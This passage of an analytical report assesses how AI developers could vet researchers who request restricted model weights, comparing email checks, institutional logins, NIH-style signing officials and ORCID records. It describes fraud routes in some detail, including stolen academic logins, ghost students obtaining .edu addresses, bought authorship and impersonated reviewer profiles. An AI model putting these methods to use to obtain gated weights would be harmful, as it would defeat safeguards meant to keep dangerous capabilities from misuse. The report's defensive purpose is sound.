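More recent British figures suggest that the supply is growing. Jisc, which runs the national academic network, searches for compromised logins belonging to its members. It found fewer than 10,000 in June 2025, a peak of more than 25,000 in May 2026, and 15,000 in June 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Tens of thousands of university account logins found on dark web* (2026). Jisc's members include colleges and public bodies as well as universities, and some of the stolen logins may no longer work. Stolen academic passwords are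 therefore easy to find, but the figures don't measure how many would let an adversary into a researcher's mailbox.

Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password much less useful. It does not help if the account owner approves the login for someone else, and STM notes that sophisticated attackers can intercept codes sent by text message. An administrator at the institution can also defeat the check by creating an account for a person who does not exist.

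STM asked 12 publishers how often they found each of ten kinds of identity fraud when they investigated dishonest papers and reviews. The publishers ranked false addresses from free email services first, stolen institutional email eighth and compromised administrators last. STM concluded that requiring a confirmed institutional identity could be one defence.

The ranking is weak evidence that institutional accounts are hard to steal. STM asked for educated guesses, and most publishers' systems accept free email addresses, so a fraudster has little reason to steal a university one. If publishers stopped accepting free addresses, some fraudsters would presumably move to stolen or purchased accounts. The second most common method was a dishonest person using their own address, which no email check can stop.

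### False students with real addresses

An adversary can get an academic email address by applying to a college that will issue one, without having to steal it. California's community colleges have open admission and teach many courses online, and criminals apply there under false or stolen identities, mostly to collect student aid. The California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office's *Fraud Frequently Asked Questions* lists "Email Account Fraud" as a separate category, in which applicants seek the .edu account that colleges typically provide during admission or enrolment. They can use the account to get free or discounted services, or to send spam or deceptive messages. Fraudulent applicants often use automated programs to obtain these accounts in bulk.

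Some criminals obtain only a college email address. Fortune (2025) reported that security experts consider even this valuable, because the address makes its holder look like a student and brings discounts on laptops, software and music streaming. Amanda Gerut, an editor at Fortune, told PBS that the address is "like a gold bar" to a scammer. The security chief of Minnesota's state college system warned legislators that fraudsters may also be after free student software and access to college email, according to the Star Tribune's *Ghost students*.

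California's community colleges receive a very large number of false applications. The Star Tribune cites a 2023 San Francisco Chronicle estimate of about 460,000 in roughly a year, nearly 20% of all applications. CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026) gives the chancellor's office's estimates of the fraudulent share: about 20% in 2021, 25% in January 2024 and 34% in spring 2025. The Los Rios district, around Sacramento, suspected fraud in 64% of the applications it received in early 2025, even though the state had already filtered them.

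Between January and March 2025, criminals took nearly $5.6 million in federal aid and over $900,000 in state aid from the California colleges. By spring 2026, reported losses had fallen to just under $1.5 million in federal aid and about $330,000 in state aid, and Los Rios flagged only about 12% of applications. National figures are less certain. ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026) reported that the FBI knew of 830,000 fraudulent aid accounts that had stolen more than $130 million. TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026) quoted officials who described the same number of accounts as "potentially fraudulent" and estimated that losses would be close to $130 million if all of them proved false. The FBI had actually identified a little over $32 million in losses.

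These figures don't include the number of working email addresses that fake students obtained. The fall in stolen aid is not good evidence that they obtained fewer. Colleges catch most fake students before they can apply for aid, but a college that issues addresses at admission may already have given them one.

#### What the colleges changed

At the start of 2024, the chancellor's office introduced identity checks by ID.me, a commercial company. According to its *Fraud prevention* page, confirmed fraudulent applications fell by half within two weeks. But the estimated share of fraudulent applications was higher in spring 2025 than before the checks began. The checks were optional for most applicants, so a criminal could decline them.

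In May 2025 the colleges' governing board voted to make every applicant verify their identity (CalMatters, 2025). A year later only about half of students were doing so, partly because applicants under 18 were difficult to verify. Colleges also bought software to detect suspicious applications. On 22 June 2026 the state began to require multi-factor authentication for applicants' accounts. Identity verification became compulsory on 11 August 2026 (Ferguson, Hadsell and Hayward, 2026, *Implementation of Required Digital Identity Verification*). It must now happen before the state passes an application to a college. Applicants who cannot complete the online check can verify in person.

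The new rule should reduce email fraud more than checks on aid payments did, because a college does not receive an application until somebody has verified the applicant. It will not stop all fraud, however. On a video call with the San Diego district, one person showed a valid-looking ID that matched their face, but their connection seemed to jump between Nairobi and Virginia. Fake students can also look active for months. According to TechSpot, criminals used AI to complete coursework and, in some cases, to simulate attendance at online classes.

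Software companies have had to allow for colleges that issue email addresses too freely. GitHub offers students free tools and partner offers, which have included credit for cloud computing. It asks for further proof, such as a dated school identity card or transcript, if it has not verified the school's domain or if the school has "lax email policies", meaning that it issues addresses before students have paid to enrol. GitHub also accepts each academic address for only one account. These rules suggest which weaknesses GitHub takes seriously, but it does not report how many false applications they stop, so it is unclear how well they work.

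GitHub lets a student whose school does not issue email addresses submit a school webpage or a letter on school letterhead that explains the policy. This is fair to the student, but a letter is easier to fake than a mailbox at a listed university. A developer vetting requests for model weights would face the same problem. Any alternative it offers to the email check has to be about as hard to cheat, or adversaries will choose the alternative.

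The college cases apply only partly to weight requests. Most of the criminals wanted money and needed thousands of accounts, while someone seeking weights needs only one. Research universities are also harder to get into than open-admission colleges, but a developer that accepts every .edu address treats both kinds of school alike. If people will enrol falsely to get software discounts, an adversary who badly wants a restricted model would probably do the same.

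### What the checks cost

Each message in an automatic email check costs well under a cent to send, and the requester spends a minute or two responding. Most of the expense is staff time spent keeping the list of domains current and helping people whose message never arrives. If this takes one working day a month at an assumed $50 an hour, a programme with Meta's 375 requests a week would spend about 25 cents per applicant. A federated login costs about the same per person, but the developer first has to join a login federation, connect its software and deal with universities that send too little information.

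An unfamiliar institution takes far more work to check, because a person has to look it up. That person might examine the kinds of evidence that SOMAR, a social media data archive at the University of Michigan, requests. SOMAR's position is similar to that of a developer releasing weights, because it lets approved researchers download some of its datasets. It refuses personal email addresses from lead researchers and asks them for a CV, their role and a link to a page that shows their current affiliation, such as a staff directory. It does not accept LinkedIn profiles or personal websites, but it does accept ResearchGate profiles, which are weaker evidence than a staff directory because researchers write much of the content themselves.

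A reviewer of weight requests would also need to confirm that the institution exists. They should find its official website through a government or accreditation register, rather than the link in the request, and check that its domain matches the one in the email address. If the staff directory does not list the requester, the reviewer can call the department at a number listed on the official site.

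This might typically take 15 minutes of staff time, or about $12.50 at the same rate, though a department could take days to reply. The cost might range from $8 for simple cases to $25 for awkward ones. If one in five of 375 weekly requests needed a lookup, the work would take about 19 hours a week, or half a full-time job. The average cost across all applicants would still be under $3. These are rough estimates, but staff time would remain the main cost even if the assumptions were off by a factor of two.

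### Which adversaries the checks stop

| Adversary | Confirmed address at a listed institution | Login with role and multi-factor authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonator | Stops look-alike addresses, but not a stolen mailbox | Stops most stolen passwords, unless the owner approves the login |
| Lone actor with false credentials | Stops someone without an account, but not a false student | Also exposes a student who claims to be staff |
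| Front organization | Stops one that is not on the list | The same, since a listed front can assign any role it likes |
| Genuine researcher who leaks | No effect | No effect |
| Genuine researcher under pressure | No effect | No effect |

The email check works best against people who make little effort, such as those who invent a university post and apply from a free address. A determined impersonator may need only a few dollars and a stolen password. Federated login with multi-factor authentication makes impersonation considerably harder, because the impersonator has to deceive the account's owner or find a dishonest administrator.

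A developer should treat student accounts separately but not refuse students outright, because doctoral students do much of the research that requires weights. It could instead require a student to name a supervisor listed in the university's staff directory, and ask the supervisor to confirm the project from their own university account. Someone who enrolled at an open-admission college just to get an account would then need a real staff member's help.

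If a comparable model is already free to download, a confirmed institutional email address is probably enough for approval. For a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, neither an address nor a login should be enough. Both are still worth requiring at the start, because doing so screens out careless applicants before a person reviews the applications.

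## What does a university's signature add?

A scientist can request weights from a university account without anyone else at the university knowing. To prevent this, a programme can require approval from a signing official, who has legal authority to bind the university and usually works in its research grants office. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, has long required this approval for access to human genetic data in its dbGaP archive.

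dbGaP is a useful comparison because approved researchers can download the data, and NIH cannot recall a copy. The comparison is weaker in two respects. NIH is mainly protecting the privacy of the people whose genes are in the archive, not preventing mass casualties. It also funds much of the research at the universities it deals with, so they have more reason to keep its trust than an AI developer's.

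### One request, from account to deletion

Marta Hallström, the hypothetical postdoctoral researcher, could not apply for data from dbGaP herself. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, applicants must be permanent employees at the level of a professor or senior researcher. Postdoctoral researchers and students can use the data only in a project that an eligible applicant oversees, so Hallström's supervisor would have to make the request.

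The supervisor needs an account in eRA Commons, NIH's online system for managing grants, and the university must be registered there. Only someone with legal signing authority can register an organization, according to Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Data Access Quick Guide dbGaP* (2020). The supervisor then selects datasets, describes the research in a paragraph or two, names any collaborators and a senior computing official, and promises to follow NIH's security rules.

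dbGaP automatically sends the request to the university's signing official, who can co-sign it or return it for changes. Investigators sometimes name themselves as the signing official, which NIH lists among the common reasons for rejection. Once the official has signed, a data-access committee of federal employees checks whether the project respects the limits that research participants set when they gave consent. The committee can approve the request, ask for changes, or reject it with a reason, after which the supervisor can correct it and resubmit.

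When a request is approved, an agreement between the supervisor, the university and NIH takes effect. The supervisor and university must report any security breach within 24 hours and follow up with a detailed written report. They need written permission to share the data with anyone outside the approved project. NIH also publishes the supervisor's name, university and project description. Developers could publish the same details, which is inexpensive and gives researchers a chance to discover that someone else has made a request in their name.

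Access lasts for one year. The supervisor must then apply to renew it or close the project, and either way must report publications and any breaches. Closing the project means deleting the data, except for encrypted copies the university must keep for its records. The signing official reviews and co-signs the statement confirming the deletion. A supervisor who moves to another university must close the project first and get the new university to sign a new request, whereas an email check creates no such duty when someone leaves.

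NIH's agreement already covers some model weights. Under an NIH notice reposted by Granted AI, the parameters of generative models that approved users develop from controlled data count as derivatives of that data, so the same limits on sharing apply. A developer could use a similar definition to keep altered versions of its own model under the original agreement.

### What the official vouches for

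The signature is most useful for establishing legal responsibility. A university that has signed can't later say that an employee obtained the files without its knowledge. However, its liability under the NIH agreement is limited, because each party bears the losses from its own activities and none promises to compensate the others. NIH can suspend the university's access to controlled genetic data, and may take further measures after repeated violations. OpenAI's terms for biology research are tougher, since most institutions must cover third-party claims.

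The signature is also good evidence of employment. The university certifies that the investigator may conduct independent research and is in "good standing", which means that it knows of no sanctions by the university, funders or regulators. NIH learns more from this than from a login that lists someone as staff. Checking that the approval really came from the official also helps. *Genomic stewardship in Alzheimer's disease* (Kuzma, Valladares and colleagues, 2026) describes a data repository whose software uses eRA Commons to confirm that both the investigator and the official have active accounts registered by their institution. An adversary would need to take over or create two accounts, which is harder than forging a letter.

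The signature is much weaker evidence of whether the investigator can be trusted. Good standing rules out known misconduct, but an official at a large university may never have met the investigator, and the NIH agreement does not require an interview or references. The official may also know nothing about the investigator's debts, political views or foreign contacts.

Some universities concentrate on how researchers will store the data. UCSD's *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests* says the university's grants office cannot approve a request until the researchers' computing systems meet a federal security standard. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* gives researchers standard wording to describe the university's secure systems, which they may not access from personal laptops. These checks would make accidental leaks and theft of model weights less likely, but they would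 not stop a researcher who intended to leak the files.

#### Do officials approve requests routinely?

Signing officials have a lot of other work. *Investigating the Roles and Responsibilities of Institutional Signing Officials* (2024) reports a survey of 56 officials at US research institutions. Just over half expected a new NIH data-sharing policy to affect more than 250 grants at their institution that year, or about one every working day. Only 23% said their institution tracked where researchers deposited data from federally funded projects.

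The survey suggests that many officials are busy and have limited knowledge of what happens to research data. But only 19% of those contacted took part, and the questions were mostly about data that universities share with others, not data their researchers request. The survey didn't measure how carefully officials read requests or how often they refuse them, so it cannot show that they approve requests as a matter of routine.

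Based on simulations, NIH (2026) estimates that an official will spend 30 minutes reviewing and certifying a new request. That is enough time to confirm the investigator's position and read the security plan, but not to investigate the person.

### Requests, waiting times and violations

NIH receives an average of 4,430 dbGaP requests a year from 1,123 investigators, or about four each. Meta's early rate of 375 requests a week for OPT-175B would come to about 19,500 a year, more than four times as many. According to an older, undated NIH overview, the agency had approved 20,272 of 30,374 requests since 2007, or two-thirds. The other third is not a refusal rate, because it probably included pending requests and ones that investigators had to revise.

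Recent evidence on waiting times is thin. The data statement in *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss*, a study whose data are in dbGaP, says the NIH committee typically responds within several weeks. Older accounts that cover the whole process give longer times. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019) puts a straightforward application for controlled data at two to three months and a complicated one at up to six. In *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014), 80 researchers who had used dbGaP reported how long their first application took, from filling in the forms to receiving the data. Thirty said less than three months and another 30 said three to four.

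By July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests and identified only 38 violations, or about 0.1%, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. Some were caused by mistakes by the scientists who supplied data, or by software faults that could have exposed data to outsiders, rather than by approved users. In other cases, users published findings before an agreed date.

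This record gives some reassurance that most approved researchers follow the rules, but it is a poor guide to how often they would leak weights. It is more than eight years old and includes only the violations that NIH learned about, often because the people involved reported them. Someone who secretly passed on a dataset is unlikely to report it. Demand is also probably lower for leaked genetic data than for a leaked model that anyone with suitable hardware can run.

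### Letting universities decide

NIH's committee makes its own decision after the university signs. *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton's proposed scheme for biological AI tools, would rely much more on the university. A researcher would apply through their institution, which would confirm their identity and role, judge whether the proposed use was legitimate, and check government sanctions lists. The company or laboratory hosting the tool would then grant access based on the institution's assurance.

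The host would first have to decide which institutions to trust. Feldman and colleagues suggest looking for a biosafety committee, federally funded research that is subject to oversight, a good compliance record, or an existing relationship with the host. The standard would rise with the danger of the tool. A small model of protein sequences might be available to many institutions, and one that can design whole genomes only to those with proven oversight.

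An institution could also sponsor someone it does not employ, such as a visiting scholar or an independent researcher. It would vet and supervise that person, and any misuse by them would damage its standing. This would give outsiders a way to get access, which NIH's rule about permanent employees does not. Feldman and colleagues add that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. It is a weak sign, because a university may refuse only because its lawyers are cautious or nobody has time to supervise a stranger.

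The main penalty would be loss of access. A host could exclude a user who lied about their research, and could exclude a whole institution that repeatedly vouched for problematic users or failed to deal with misconduct. Hosts would share their exclusion lists, so that a person or institution excluded by one could not move to another.

Developers releasing weights could also share such a list. It wouldn't affect files someone already had, but it could stop that person from downloading other restricted models. However, one developer's mistake would count against an honest researcher with every developer using the list. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host, which is not enough for a shared list. Each entry should at least state the reason and have an expiry date, and the researcher should be able to get an error corrected for every developer through a single appeal.

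Feldman and colleagues exclude open weights because the scheme's other two layers require a hosted model, so allowing a download would depend entirely on the university vouching for the researcher. The US Justice Department assesses the security risk of each person who handles dangerous pathogens, rather than leaving the vetting entirely to institutions.

### Is the burden really small?

Feldman and colleagues describe the friction for researchers as "minimal". They argue that researchers already need approval for grants and laboratory work, so a single request for access would add little. NIH's figures for form-filling support this, at 45 minutes for the investigator and 30 for the signing official.

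A researcher requesting NIH data may spend less than an hour on the form and then wait two months. Much of the work happens before the university official signs. NC State requires researchers to apply to its ethics board for every request for controlled genetic data and to prepare a security plan with the university's security staff. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* reports that requests at UC Santa Cruz went through several levels of internal review, including review by the university's lawyers. NIH also requires approval again every year to renew access.

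Requests for weights could be quicker, because most would not involve data about human participants and so would not need an ethics board. NIH's new system also reduces the work. Investigators can renew an unchanged project through a shorter procedure, collaborators at other institutions can join one application instead of each submitting an identical one, and officials can now transfer applications to a colleague.

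The burden also depends on the university. One that handles dbGaP requests every week already has an official, a security plan and a secure computing system. A small college may have none of these, and its first request could take months. A developer could reduce the burden by publishing one standard agreement for all its models, so that a university's lawyers need to read it only once.

### How a genuine signature can mislead

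A signature is only as trustworthy as the institution behind it. If a university's leaders want the weights for a government or a company that could not get them openly, the university's official will sign, and every account and telephone number will be genuine. An invented institution can also provide a signature. Medicines Discovery Catapult gives a chief executive as an example of someone who can register an organization in eRA Commons. NIH does not let investigators be their own signing official, so a false company needs at least two people, but that is not much of an obstacle. A developer therefore needs other evidence that an institution is real before it accepts a signature.

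NIH has overlooked a risk that a university's signature does not address. *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health To Strengthen Controls*, an audit by the US health department's inspector general, found that NIH did not consider the risk posed by foreign investigators when it gave them access. NIH now bars institutions in "countries of concern", as a draft NIH policy notes. The rule is simple to apply, but it excludes honest scientists there and does not stop an organization elsewhere from acting for one of those countries.

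Honest officials may also lack the knowledge to judge a request for weights. For genetic data, they can draw on ethics boards and years of NIH guidance, but few universities are likely to have an office that can say whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether an experiment needs the weights rather than API access. An official asked to certify that the research is safe will probably either refuse or sign without knowing whether it is.

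Developers should instead ask officials to confirm facts they can check. An official can confirm that the requester holds a particular post, that the university knows about the project, that its security staff have approved the storage, and that it accepts the agreement. Someone who understands the research, such as a reviewer at the developer, can then judge whether the research needs the weights. NIH similarly divides the work among the official, the university's computing staff and the data-access committee.

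#### When the penalty is too severe

Excluding a whole university would punish hundreds of researchers for what one of them did. A developer might hesitate to do this to a famous university, especially one whose scientists test the developer's models for safety. If universities notice this hesitation, they have less reason to fear the penalty. But if they expect the developer to enforce it, they have a reason to keep quiet about leaks that the developer relies on them to report.

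Counting leaks would also be unfair to large universities. Suppose a university has 400 approved researchers, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak is about 33%, and the chance of two or more is about 6%. An institute with five equally careful researchers has only a 0.5% chance of any leak. A rule that excluded institutions after one or even two leaks would often exclude large universities that had vetted their staff as well as small institutions had.

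Smaller penalties would be more credible. After a leak, the developer could suspend the laboratory involved and pause new requests from the university until it had investigated. The developer could exclude the whole university only if its officials signed false statements, concealed a leak or ignored repeated warnings. A university that promptly reported an honest mistake would lose much less than one that hid it.

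All of these penalties depend on tracing the leak to a university, so the developer would need to mark each copy, as Google does for AlphaFold 3.

### Staff time on both sides

NIH estimates how long each step takes investigators and officials, and uses average US wages of $49.01 an hour for investigators and $59.83 for officials. The table applies these wages to a single request.

| Step | Investigator | Signing official | Combined wage cost |
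|---|---|---|---|
| New request | 45 minutes | 30 minutes | About $67 |
| Renewal or closure | 15 minutes | 18 minutes | About $30 |

These figures leave out ethics boards, lawyers and security staff, so a university would spend more than this, perhaps several times more on its first request. At Meta's rate of 375 requests a week, signing officials would together spend about 188 hours a week on new requests, or roughly five full-time jobs. Several hundred universities could manage that between them, though a few large ones would do much of the work unpaid.

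The developer's share could be small. Suppose its staff spend an hour enrolling each of 1,000 institutions, including finding the right official through an independent source, and then five minutes on each request. At $50 an hour, this would cost about $7 per request in the first year, and less once most institutions had enrolled. These are rough guesses, and they assume software handles the signatures and reminders.

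Judging the research itself would take far more of the developer's staff time. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (2024), an international survey of data-access committee members, found that 52% of committees gave each request to a subset of members, such as two or three, and 37% used the full committee. If three reviewers each spent 20 minutes on every request, 375 requests a week would take 375 hours, or more than nine full-time jobs. The developer could avoid most of this work by letting universities judge the research, as Feldman and colleagues propose, but it would then depend on officials who may not understand the risks.

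Such a system takes staff and money to run. NIH spends about $7.5 million a year on staff and computing for dbGaP, or roughly $1,700 per access request. That overstates the cost of vetting, because it also pays for registering studies and receiving data, which a developer releasing a few models would not have to do.

Requiring a university's signature means the university has to know about the project, approve the storage and answer for what happens to the files. This makes more sense for a model that would give recipients a substantial new capability. It is not worth weeks of delay for a model much like one that is already free to download.

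## What can ORCID and publications show?

A university's signing official can confirm that a scientist holds a post, but may not be able to judge whether the scientist's work needs a model's weights. The scientist's earlier publications are better evidence of that. Many researchers link their publications to an ORCID iD, a free 16-character identifier that also connects them to their jobs, degrees and grants. The non-profit that runs the system, also called ORCID, had 10.65 million yearly active researchers and 1,518 member organizations in December 2025.

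### Who fills in a record

Anyone with an email address can register with ORCID, which does not verify users' identities or prevent duplicate records (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025, *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*). Users can enter their own jobs, degrees and publications, so a new user could claim a professorship within minutes.

Member organizations can also add entries, with the researcher's permission. A university can confirm a job, a funder a grant, and a publisher an article. ORCID (2022) calls these entries "trust markers" and displays the source of each one. Its membership terms require organizations to add accurate data. If a member knowingly adds something false and refuses to correct it, ORCID may delete the entry and end the membership, according to STM, the publishers' trade association.

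Few jobs listed in ORCID have a trust marker showing that an institution added them. SCImago Lab's *Institution-Asserted ORCID Affiliations as Indicators of Research Performance and Institutional Standing* (2026) analysed ORCID's 2024 public data file, which contained 12.9 million affiliations. Institutions had added 316,085 of them, or about 2.5%, and researchers had entered almost all the rest. The institution-added share was 1.71% at institutions in the top quarter of SCImago's ranking and 0.24% at those in the bottom quarter.

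These figures count affiliations rather than people, and they leave out publications. According to ORCID, publishers have added more markers than any other kind of member, so markers on publications are probably more common. The share of researchers with any marker is likely to be well above 2.5%.

Since 2024, researchers have also been able to display the domain of an institutional email address they have confirmed with ORCID. When ORCID announced the feature, about 2.9 million active records had such a domain, but most of these domains were hidden because they inherited the privacy setting of the full address. A developer could ask requesters to make theirs visible, but it should not count the domain as extra evidence if it has already confirmed the same address itself.

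### Reading one record

ORCID publishes a summary of a demonstration record for a researcher named Sofia Maria Hernandez Garcia. The table shows how someone vetting a request for model weights could read it.

| Entry | Source | Value to a vetter |
|---|---|---|
| Registration in October 2013 | ORCID | Rules out a record invented for this request |
| Associate professor, New Arizona State University, since September 2015 | Herself | None until the university confirms it |
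| Engagement lead at ORCID, May 2014 to September 2019 | Member organization | Good evidence of a past job |
| Email domain orcid.org | ORCID, after she confirmed an address | Shows access to a mailbox there, possibly long ago |
| PhD, London School of Physics, and other qualifications | Herself | None until the institutions confirm them |
| Invited professorship in Bordeaux | Herself | None |
| One grant | Herself | Little, unless the funder lists it publicly |
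| Seven publications or other works | Herself for four, member organizations for three | The three are worth opening |
| Two peer reviews | Member organizations | Some, since researchers cannot add reviews by hand |

Taken at face value, the record describes an associate professor with a doctorate, but its validated entries show only that she worked at ORCID until 2019, has three works to her name and has reviewed two papers. None of them confirms where she works now, and her only visible email domain belongs to her former employer. She could still be telling the truth, since few universities add jobs to ORCID. The vetter should ask her to log in through her university, which would settle the question in a minute or two.

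The vetter also has to check where each of the three validated works appeared and read at least its abstract. A green tick beside a work means that a member organization supplied the entry, which it may do without any review of the research. DataCite, for example, issues DOIs, the permanent identifiers for documents and datasets. According to DataCite's *Why don’t my works have a trust marker in ORCID*, a researcher can turn on automatic updates and get a tick for any work whose DataCite entry includes their iD. Some repositories that issue these DOIs accept uploads without peer review, so a requester could probably get a tick by uploading a worthless document.

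### Inventing a researcher

An adversary can build a false academic history from nothing. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated or poor-quality papers, have done this for years. In *Paper Mill Use of Fake Personas to Manipulate the Peer Review Process*, Kersjes traced 55 articles in four Springer Nature journals to one mill, which had created 26 fictitious researchers between 2013 and 2020. The mill first got two of them accepted as co-authors. Once its fictitious researchers had publications, it suggested them as reviewers for its later papers, which helped it publish more of those papers.

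Thirteen of the 26 fictitious researchers became published authors. Journals sent those 13 a total of 68 invitations to review, compared with 25 for the 13 without publications. In 48 of the articles, the mill cited at least two papers by its other fictitious researchers. Software that counted publications, citations and reviews might have rated some of them highly. Springer Nature exposed them by asking their listed institutions, which confirmed that they did not work there. A developer could do the same by calling the department.

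An impatient adversary can buy a place on somebody else's paper. For *BuyTheBy*, Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses that sell authorship and similar credentials. The median price for first authorship of an article was $788, and prices ranged from $57 to $5,631. The median for fifth place was $420. Three first authorships at the median price would cost less than $2,400. The sample is not representative, because the researchers chose sellers whose advertisements were easy to collect, but at these prices most people could afford a plausible record.

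Bought authorship is a particular problem for AI developers because paper mills sell authorship of papers at engineering conferences, where many computer scientists publish. Brainard (2026), in *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published*, reports a study of 4,407 paper titles that suspected mills advertised for conferences of the IEEE, a large engineering society, between 2021 and 2025. An author slot cost as little as $64, and nearly half of the papers were later published. The IEEE has retracted 66 of them, so a vetter who checked only for retractions would have missed about 97% of the published papers.

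Someone who buys a place on a paper can have a real ORCID iD, and a reputable publisher may add a genuine trust marker to the paper. The record is then accurate except for the implication that the buyer did the research. A short conversation is a better test than any database, because a buyer may struggle to explain why a method was chosen and what went wrong, which someone who wrote the paper can usually do.

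Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, assembled 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles and found that fraudulent publications were growing in number much faster than legitimate ones. They also cite publishers who suspect up to one in seven of their submissions. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) gives an estimate of 2% across all journals. The two figures are compatible if mills concentrate on certain publishers. Neither figure measures how many people requesting weights would have a false record, since most customers of paper mills presumably want a degree or a promotion.

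Language models have made false papers even cheaper. The journal publisher JMIR reports that an AI-generated manuscript in a fake journal costs a few hundred dollars. According to 404 Media's *The AI ghosts contaminating academic publishing*, researchers at Samsung and the University of Warsaw searched for names that language models often give to invented experts. They found 1,655 records with real DataCite DOIs on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. The records credited these non-existent authors, named non-existent journals and had false publication dates.

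The age of an ORCID record can expose an identity invented in a hurry. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen's *How Identifiers Can Help Publishers Do a Better Job* (2024) described retracted papers whose authors had all created their ORCID iDs within a few minutes of each other, 16 days before acceptance. Software can easily detect that pattern, but it will not catch an adversary who registered an iD three years ago and waited, which costs nothing.

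### Borrowing a real researcher's record

An impersonator can skip this work by claiming the history of a real scientist. Shah and colleagues describe 94 false profiles that staff at OpenReview, a platform for reviewing conference papers, uncovered in 2024 and 2025. Dishonest researchers had signed up as reviewers using other people's names, affiliations and publications. Conference organizers checked that the publications met their requirements and accepted the impostors as reviewers. The impostors then tried to get assigned to their own papers so they could recommend them.

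All 94 had confirmed an email address, and 92 of the addresses belonged to reputable universities. Many of these were aliases that resembled the real scientist's name. The organizers had looked at real experts' publications but had not established that the applicant had written them. Retraction Watch's *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (2025) reports Shah's guess that about one in 200 reviewer profiles at AI conferences could be false.

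Asking requesters to type their ORCID iD into a form doesn't prove that the iD is theirs, because ORCID iDs are public and an impersonator can copy one from a web page as easily as a name. STM compares a researcher's history to a bank customer's credit history, which only helps the person who can enter the PIN. It prefers a verified person with no academic history to an impressive history that nobody can tie to the applicant, because a verified person can at least be held to account.

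ORCID sign-in confirms that the requester controls a particular iD. It works much like a university login, except that ORCID sends the developer the account's iD. The developer can then read the public record for that iD. Shah and colleagues recommend this method for matching reviewers to their earlier papers.

Marta Hallström, the hypothetical postdoctoral researcher, has an ORCID record with three validated papers. An impersonator who types her iD into a form gets credit for all three. If applicants must sign in to ORCID instead, the impersonator has to steal her password or create a new account in her name. They could add her papers to the new account by hand, but the entries would have no tick because they didn't come from a publisher. The account would also be only days old. A search for her name would probably turn up the original record, though many honest researchers have duplicate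 records or share a name with someone.

Many real publications have no link to an ORCID iD. Richardson and colleagues could not find an iD for 91.2% of the authors named in *PLOS ONE*, a large scientific journal. A requester without a useful ORCID record could instead prove control of the email address printed on one of their papers, if they still have access to it. This adapts a suggestion by Shah and colleagues, who would check whether a reviewer used the same address to submit earlier work.

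A name on a paper does not always mean that the person agreed to be an author. Some predatory journals publish articles under the names of established scientists without their knowledge. The cardiologist Eric Topol discovered in April 2026 that his name had been misused this way, according to JMIR. A vetter who finds a strange paper in an otherwise sensible record should ask about it before treating it as evidence against the requester.

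### The publishers' framework

In March 2025 STM proposed a Researcher Identity Verification Framework to help journals with these problems. STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* describes its four parts. A publisher assesses the risk of fraud in a given role and journal, offers several ways to verify identity, acts in proportion to the trust the evidence supports, and feeds what it learns back into the system.

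The verification routes include institutional login, institutional email, ORCID with trust markers, a phone or video call, and a passport check by a commercial service. In a later presentation, STM asked whether each route established the person's identity, provided evidence of academic work, and gave the publisher a way to hold someone accountable. A free email address does none of these. STM also advises publishers to follow the "chain of accountability" by asking which organization vouches for each claim.

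Most of this would suit gated releases. A developer could set a higher standard for a more dangerous model, let requesters choose among verification routes, and offer API access when the evidence isn't strong enough to allow a download. STM also wants publishers to add verified claims to ORCID records. A developer could similarly record that it had approved someone for a restricted model, but this needs more care because other developers might rely on a mistaken approval and repeat the mistake.

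By 2026 few publishers had put the framework into practice. In November 2025, The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* reported that STM still planned to work with early adopters. That same month, the publishing software company ChronosHub proposed starting with optional checks and testing trust markers. Its *Trust Through Verification* (2025) calls the effect of identity checks on research integrity "still a hypothesis". In April 2026 Tim Lloyd, who is a member of the STM group and whose company sells identity services, wrote that "relatively little has changed". Most editorial systems still accepted a personal email address as proof of identity.

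Lloyd gives several reasons. Researchers' circumstances differ so much that no single method works for all of them, and many publishers depend on a few software suppliers that are slow to change. Editors also have easier tools for detecting plagiarism and manipulated images. Some of the proposed methods, including trust markers and passport checks, still need testing. STM had earlier identified a commercial obstacle: authors who dislike a strict check may submit to a less demanding journal.

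Slow adoption therefore doesn't show that the checks fail, but it does mean that nobody has good data on how well they work. Developers have less reason to worry about losing applicants, at least when no comparable model is available elsewhere. However, Lloyd's argument for modest checks depends on paper mills needing to create false identities cheaply and in bulk. A small extra cost per identity can make a mill unprofitable but would hardly deter an adversary who needs only one.

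### Need, competence and intent

Publications are most useful for judging whether a request makes sense. Suppose Hallström changed the internal values of small open models in her earlier papers and now wants to repeat the experiments on a larger one. Her request follows from her work, and the papers show that she has the skill to use the weights. If she had only published measurements of how chatbots answer survey questions, a reviewer would want to know why an API was no longer enough. One relevant paper that the requester can explain is better evidence than 40 unrelated ones, even if it has few citations and appeared in a little-known journal.

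An unusually long publication list may be a warning. Lloyd notes that fraudulent identities tend to have either no history or an unrealistically large one, because paper mills reuse any identity that gets through. Some honest researchers also publish a great deal, especially heads of large laboratories, so a long list should lead to questions rather than an automatic refusal.

Publications are almost no evidence of what someone will do with the weights, although an established researcher has a reputation to lose. Skill can even increase the danger, because it makes a person better able to remove a model's safeguards. A developer should use the publication record to decide whether a requester needs the weights, and should not lower its other requirements because the record is outstanding.

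### What the check costs

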